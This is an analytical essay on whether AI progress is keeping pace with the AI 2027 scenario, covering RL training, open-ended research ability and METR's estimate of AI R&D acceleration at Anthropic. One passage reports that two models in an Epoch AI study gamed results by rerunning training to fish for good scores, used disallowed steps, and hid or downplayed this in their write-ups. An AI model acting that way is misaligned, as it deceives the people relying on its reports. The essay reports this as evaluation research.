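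Greenblatt thought companies could afford far better environments than they had, and he did not predict a stall. OpenAI was spending perhaps $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic perhaps $6 billion, so a large company could plausibly spend $1 billion on environments. That would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or 10 million at $100 each, which is about the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time. He estimated that training on one hard software task costs roughly $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. It would be reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the environment, especially since a company can reuse it for later models.

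Greenblatt also doubted that AIs would soon build their own environments without much human help, the scenario imagined in the reply to Patel. He guessed that human engineers take a few days to design a good new type of environment, so an AI would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours, which he expected in about three years. Before then, AIs would help people build environments, and he expected any acceleration from this to be gradual. He became more bullish in 2026, after AI did much better on long, easily checked software tasks than he had expected.

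### Research without a score

Even with cheaper training and better environments, it would remain unclear how well AI can work when nobody can score the results. This was FutureSearch's main concern in April 2025, when its forecasters allowed much more time than Lifland or Jurkovic for AI to learn to work without tests or clear instructions. Lifland and Jurkovic published FutureSearch's reasons. On RE-Bench, an agent can check its score at any time. In the two sets of results that FutureSearch cited, agents checked 25.3 and 36.8 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times an hour. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings and seeing whether the score improved.

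These figures show that the agents relied on the score, but not how well they would have done without it. FutureSearch's forecasters also expected the difference between agents and people to shrink. They thought that an AI able to do the best human work on RE-Bench, and then to manage long and complex projects, would probably depend on the score about as much as people do. Their other worry, which may last longer, was that an AI working in a real company without clear instructions would need abilities that hidden tests don't measure. It would have to remember what dozens of people want, decide between them when they conflict, and notice when the company's goals change.

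In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argued that most evaluations of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, use tasks with easily checked results, where progress has been fastest. Their first tests suggest that agents can't yet do open-ended research. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and think the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. The gap could also grow while AI improves rapidly at both kinds of task, so it doesn't show when AI will be good enough at open-ended tasks to automate research.

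Patel answers that AI research is easier to check than it looks. Companies can measure whether a method makes models better without understanding why it works. In pretraining, they can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They could also measure how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, replied that choosing a measure a model can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel responded that real advances tend to improve many measures at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation but also worked for predicting text and generating images. Checking many measures reduces the danger of a model gaming one of them, but people still had to think of the transformer before anyone could test it.

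O'Neill gave an example that is harder for Patel to answer. He distinguished research towards a measurable goal from research that changes the goal. DeepMind had tried to develop intelligence through games, and then Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next piece of text. O'Neill thought this was a leap of human intuition, not the result of optimising any measure, and said nobody knew whether AI could do the same. Ord has made a similar point about AI systems in mathematics, and Patel quotes him as saying there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions". Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. That is a good reason to expect AI to get a long way with existing ideas, but it doesn't show how far AI research can go without new ones.

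By late 2026 some sceptics expected AI to take over much of the engineering. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), Nathan Lambert predicted that within a few years models would be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips. He thought this would make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

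## The points in dispute and the evidence on each

### Whether progress has stalled

If training had become too expensive, or the skills it teaches had failed to carry over, real progress should by now have fallen far behind the scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured how fast reality had moved on each numerical prediction, as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Averaging across categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered these a worse guide.

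The individual results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model set to the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve that the forecasters originally published, which contained an error.

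By August the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. New data had raised the estimate, but a change of method probably had too. The August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had been far off. The forecasters are also grading their own predictions, and some of the measures, such as company valuations, have little to do with what AI can do. Still, at 75% of the scenario's pace, reality would have been only four months behind after 16 months.

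Ruthenis said mathematics was the field that might prove him wrong. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). The main result is proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These results are strong evidence against Ruthenis's view that language models can solve only problems close to those in their training data. They are much weaker evidence against his other prediction, that RL won't generalise beyond fields where answers are easy to check, because mathematics is one of those fields.

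### Whether skill carries over to work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 update for Redwood Research gives an idea of how much easy checking helps. He considered software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He thought the public models of 1 March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. He put the gap with METR's tasks at twentyfold, five times what he had expected, but thought it might be well above a hundredfold. The horizon was much shorter at a 90% success rate.

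Part of his evidence came from his own trials. He gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, with instructions that took him an hour or two to write. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor.

An agent on such a project can write its own tests, fix whatever fails them and repeat, so an early mistake rarely ruins the result. Easy checking therefore helps both when the company trains the model and while the agent works. To separate the two effects, Greenblatt considered tasks that a company can check during training but an agent can't easily check for itself. He thought AI was much worse at these than at tasks it could check, and that performance fell much less between these and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, most of the twentyfold gap comes from the agent being able to test its work as it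 goes, and skills learned through RL carry over better than the gap suggests. This also fits his impression that the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work inside AI companies isn't growing rapidly.

Research went less well in Greenblatt's trials. He asked agents to improve part of an AI system that was already well optimised, and they made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They mostly made small adjustments, and were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them. He thought taste was improving substantially more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. An AI would need taste at least as good as that of top human experts to use expensive experiments more efficiently than they do, and such taste seemed to him at least several years away.

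In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn reported something close to that in *TasteVal*. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests that they matched these experts around the summer. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead had already cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on verifiable tasks.

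Epoch AI's results from the same month look very different. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a single AI chip and no internet access. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Humans had invented it recently, and neither model had seen it.

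Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and some of its gain came from steps that the task's rules didn't allow. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye credited it with 15%. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up at all.

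An earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in work that was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

| Study | Who ran the experiments | Measure of success | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A fixed coding agent | Efficiency with computing power | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 times the best human attempts |
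| Epoch AI | The model under test | Gain over a strong existing method | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | 15% of the human method's gain at best |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The agents under test | Verdict of the original authors | Agents available by July 2026 | Both results rejected |

The studies measure different parts of research, so they don't contradict each other. TasteVal doesn't penalize a model for running well-chosen experiments badly, but Epoch AI's study does, and execution was a problem there. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data, still couldn't fully match its result. Fable 5.1 started to implement the paper's method but gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch AI also set a harder standard, because it compared models with a method that had been published because it worked, while TasteVal compared them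 with experts who also had to start the tasks from scratch. Better models explain some of the difference, since Opus 5.5 came out after the other two studies' main tests. All three samples are small, at eight tasks, one invention and two research questions.

A larger study also found that models execute competently but show little originality. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks in AI research and engineering, with three attempts at each task and 2 to 12 hours per attempt. The models usually produced working code, scoring between 0.88 and 0.97 out of 1 for execution. But when language models judged the novelty of each model's best solution to each task, they counted only three of the 252 as new approaches. The researchers called the agents "engineering optimizers", a description that also fits much of the work human engineers do at AI companies.

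Judging research without running it is harder still. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. On the 92 pairs in the final set, the researchers' estimated agreement with each other was 77%. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Without the discussion and a filter for confident answers, the labels marking the better proposal in each pair matched other researchers' views only 53% of the time, so it isn't clear that this kind of judgment is a single skill that a company could train.

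Models have also improved at some ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. In an earlier, smaller test, models had failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, now scored 65%. This is evidence against a prediction that models would improve only at tasks that are easy to check, although companies may have trained them on similar work.

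### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

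The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

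Outsiders can't check much of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

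METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues estimated from these figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. 80% of the extra 0.9 in the index's growth is about 0.7, which roughly gives the same answer. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The group had then judged AI's contribution to research to be well behind the scenario, but now judged it to be five months ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's figure and thought others should have expected it.

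To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress comes partly from growth in computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times as much labour.

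Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, noted that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Such reports are weak evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people using AI tools reported working a median of 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Experiments would be better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. Some developers refused to work without AI, and METR (2026) reported in February that it couldn't reliably measure the time people spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

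Anthropic and its reviewers interpret the evidence differently. The company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also called it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

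Another problem with using the figure of two as evidence about automated research is that the index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, on which RL works best. With AI's help, Anthropic could be improving quickly at those tasks but more slowly at open-ended research. But if METR is right about the cause, AI is already useful in an AI company's actual research, which includes plenty of work that no benchmark covers. It can evidently help without being able to do a whole project alone, which is what Epoch AI's test required.

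### Whether RL on long tasks caused the gains

Even a large speed-up from AI wouldn't show that reinforcement learning on long tasks produced the useful skills, because models have also improved through pretraining and better scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model tools, splits up large jobs and repeats the model's instructions.

Greenblatt suspected that taste comes mostly from pretraining, or else from RL in the relevant field, and didn't think it carried over well between fields. Pretraining was improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall, which would explain why taste lagged. He also expected companies to increase training compute substantially in 2026, mostly for pretraining. If they did, the rapid improvement in taste that TasteVal measured could come from larger pretraining runs, from RL on research tasks or from both, whereas AI 2027 relies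 on RL to improve taste.

Scaffolding made a large difference in Greenblatt's biggest projects, where a simple setup wasn't enough. But he didn't think it explained most of the twentyfold gap, because AI seemed to be limited by ability on METR's tasks. Li and colleagues tested the effect more directly by running GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in a shared scaffold and in the scaffolds built for each model. The models' own scaffolds made results more consistent across attempts but hardly changed the best scores.

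The clearest public experiment on long-task practice used imitation rather than RL. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,535 task environments in which an agent works by typing commands. They ran a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the tasks and kept 2,852 of its attempts. These averaged about 53 exchanges with the computer, compared with 4 to 16 in other collections. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to copy the attempts.

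| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 41.6% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench (office automation, full passes) | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| VitaBench (services such as travel and delivery) | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.7% | 93.3% |

The trained model improved on all 12 tests, including several with no command-line work. This supports the claim that practice at long tasks teaches habits that are useful in other kinds of work. It is also relevant to the training inefficiency that Ord described, because recorded attempts provide feedback at every step. Another model, trained from the same starting point on about 11 times as many attempts, reached only 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

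However, all of these tests have answers that can be scored, so they don't show that the skills carry over to research that can't be scored. The method also needs a better model to copy. The company with the best model would have to give its own model more time and copy the best attempts, as the scenario's company does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may also have learned to work this way through RL. The experiment therefore shows that long practice helps, but not that RL is the only or best way to provide it.

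An AI company could separate the causes by giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of RL on long tasks, then running every copy in the same scaffold on open-ended work unlike anything in the training. Anthropic already has some of the relevant figures but hasn't published them. The data METR saw included measures of pretraining and RL and the computing power spent on each.

Other measurements would help settle how far the training can go. One is the cost of giving models the kind of practice in every major occupation that they have had in coding and mathematics, and how quickly that cost falls as AI takes over building the training environments. Another is how much a model improves at skills it never practised, and whether that improvement grows as models get larger and train on more varied tasks. Companies say little about their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell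 whether a model that does well at a seemingly new task has worked out how to do it or has practised something very similar.
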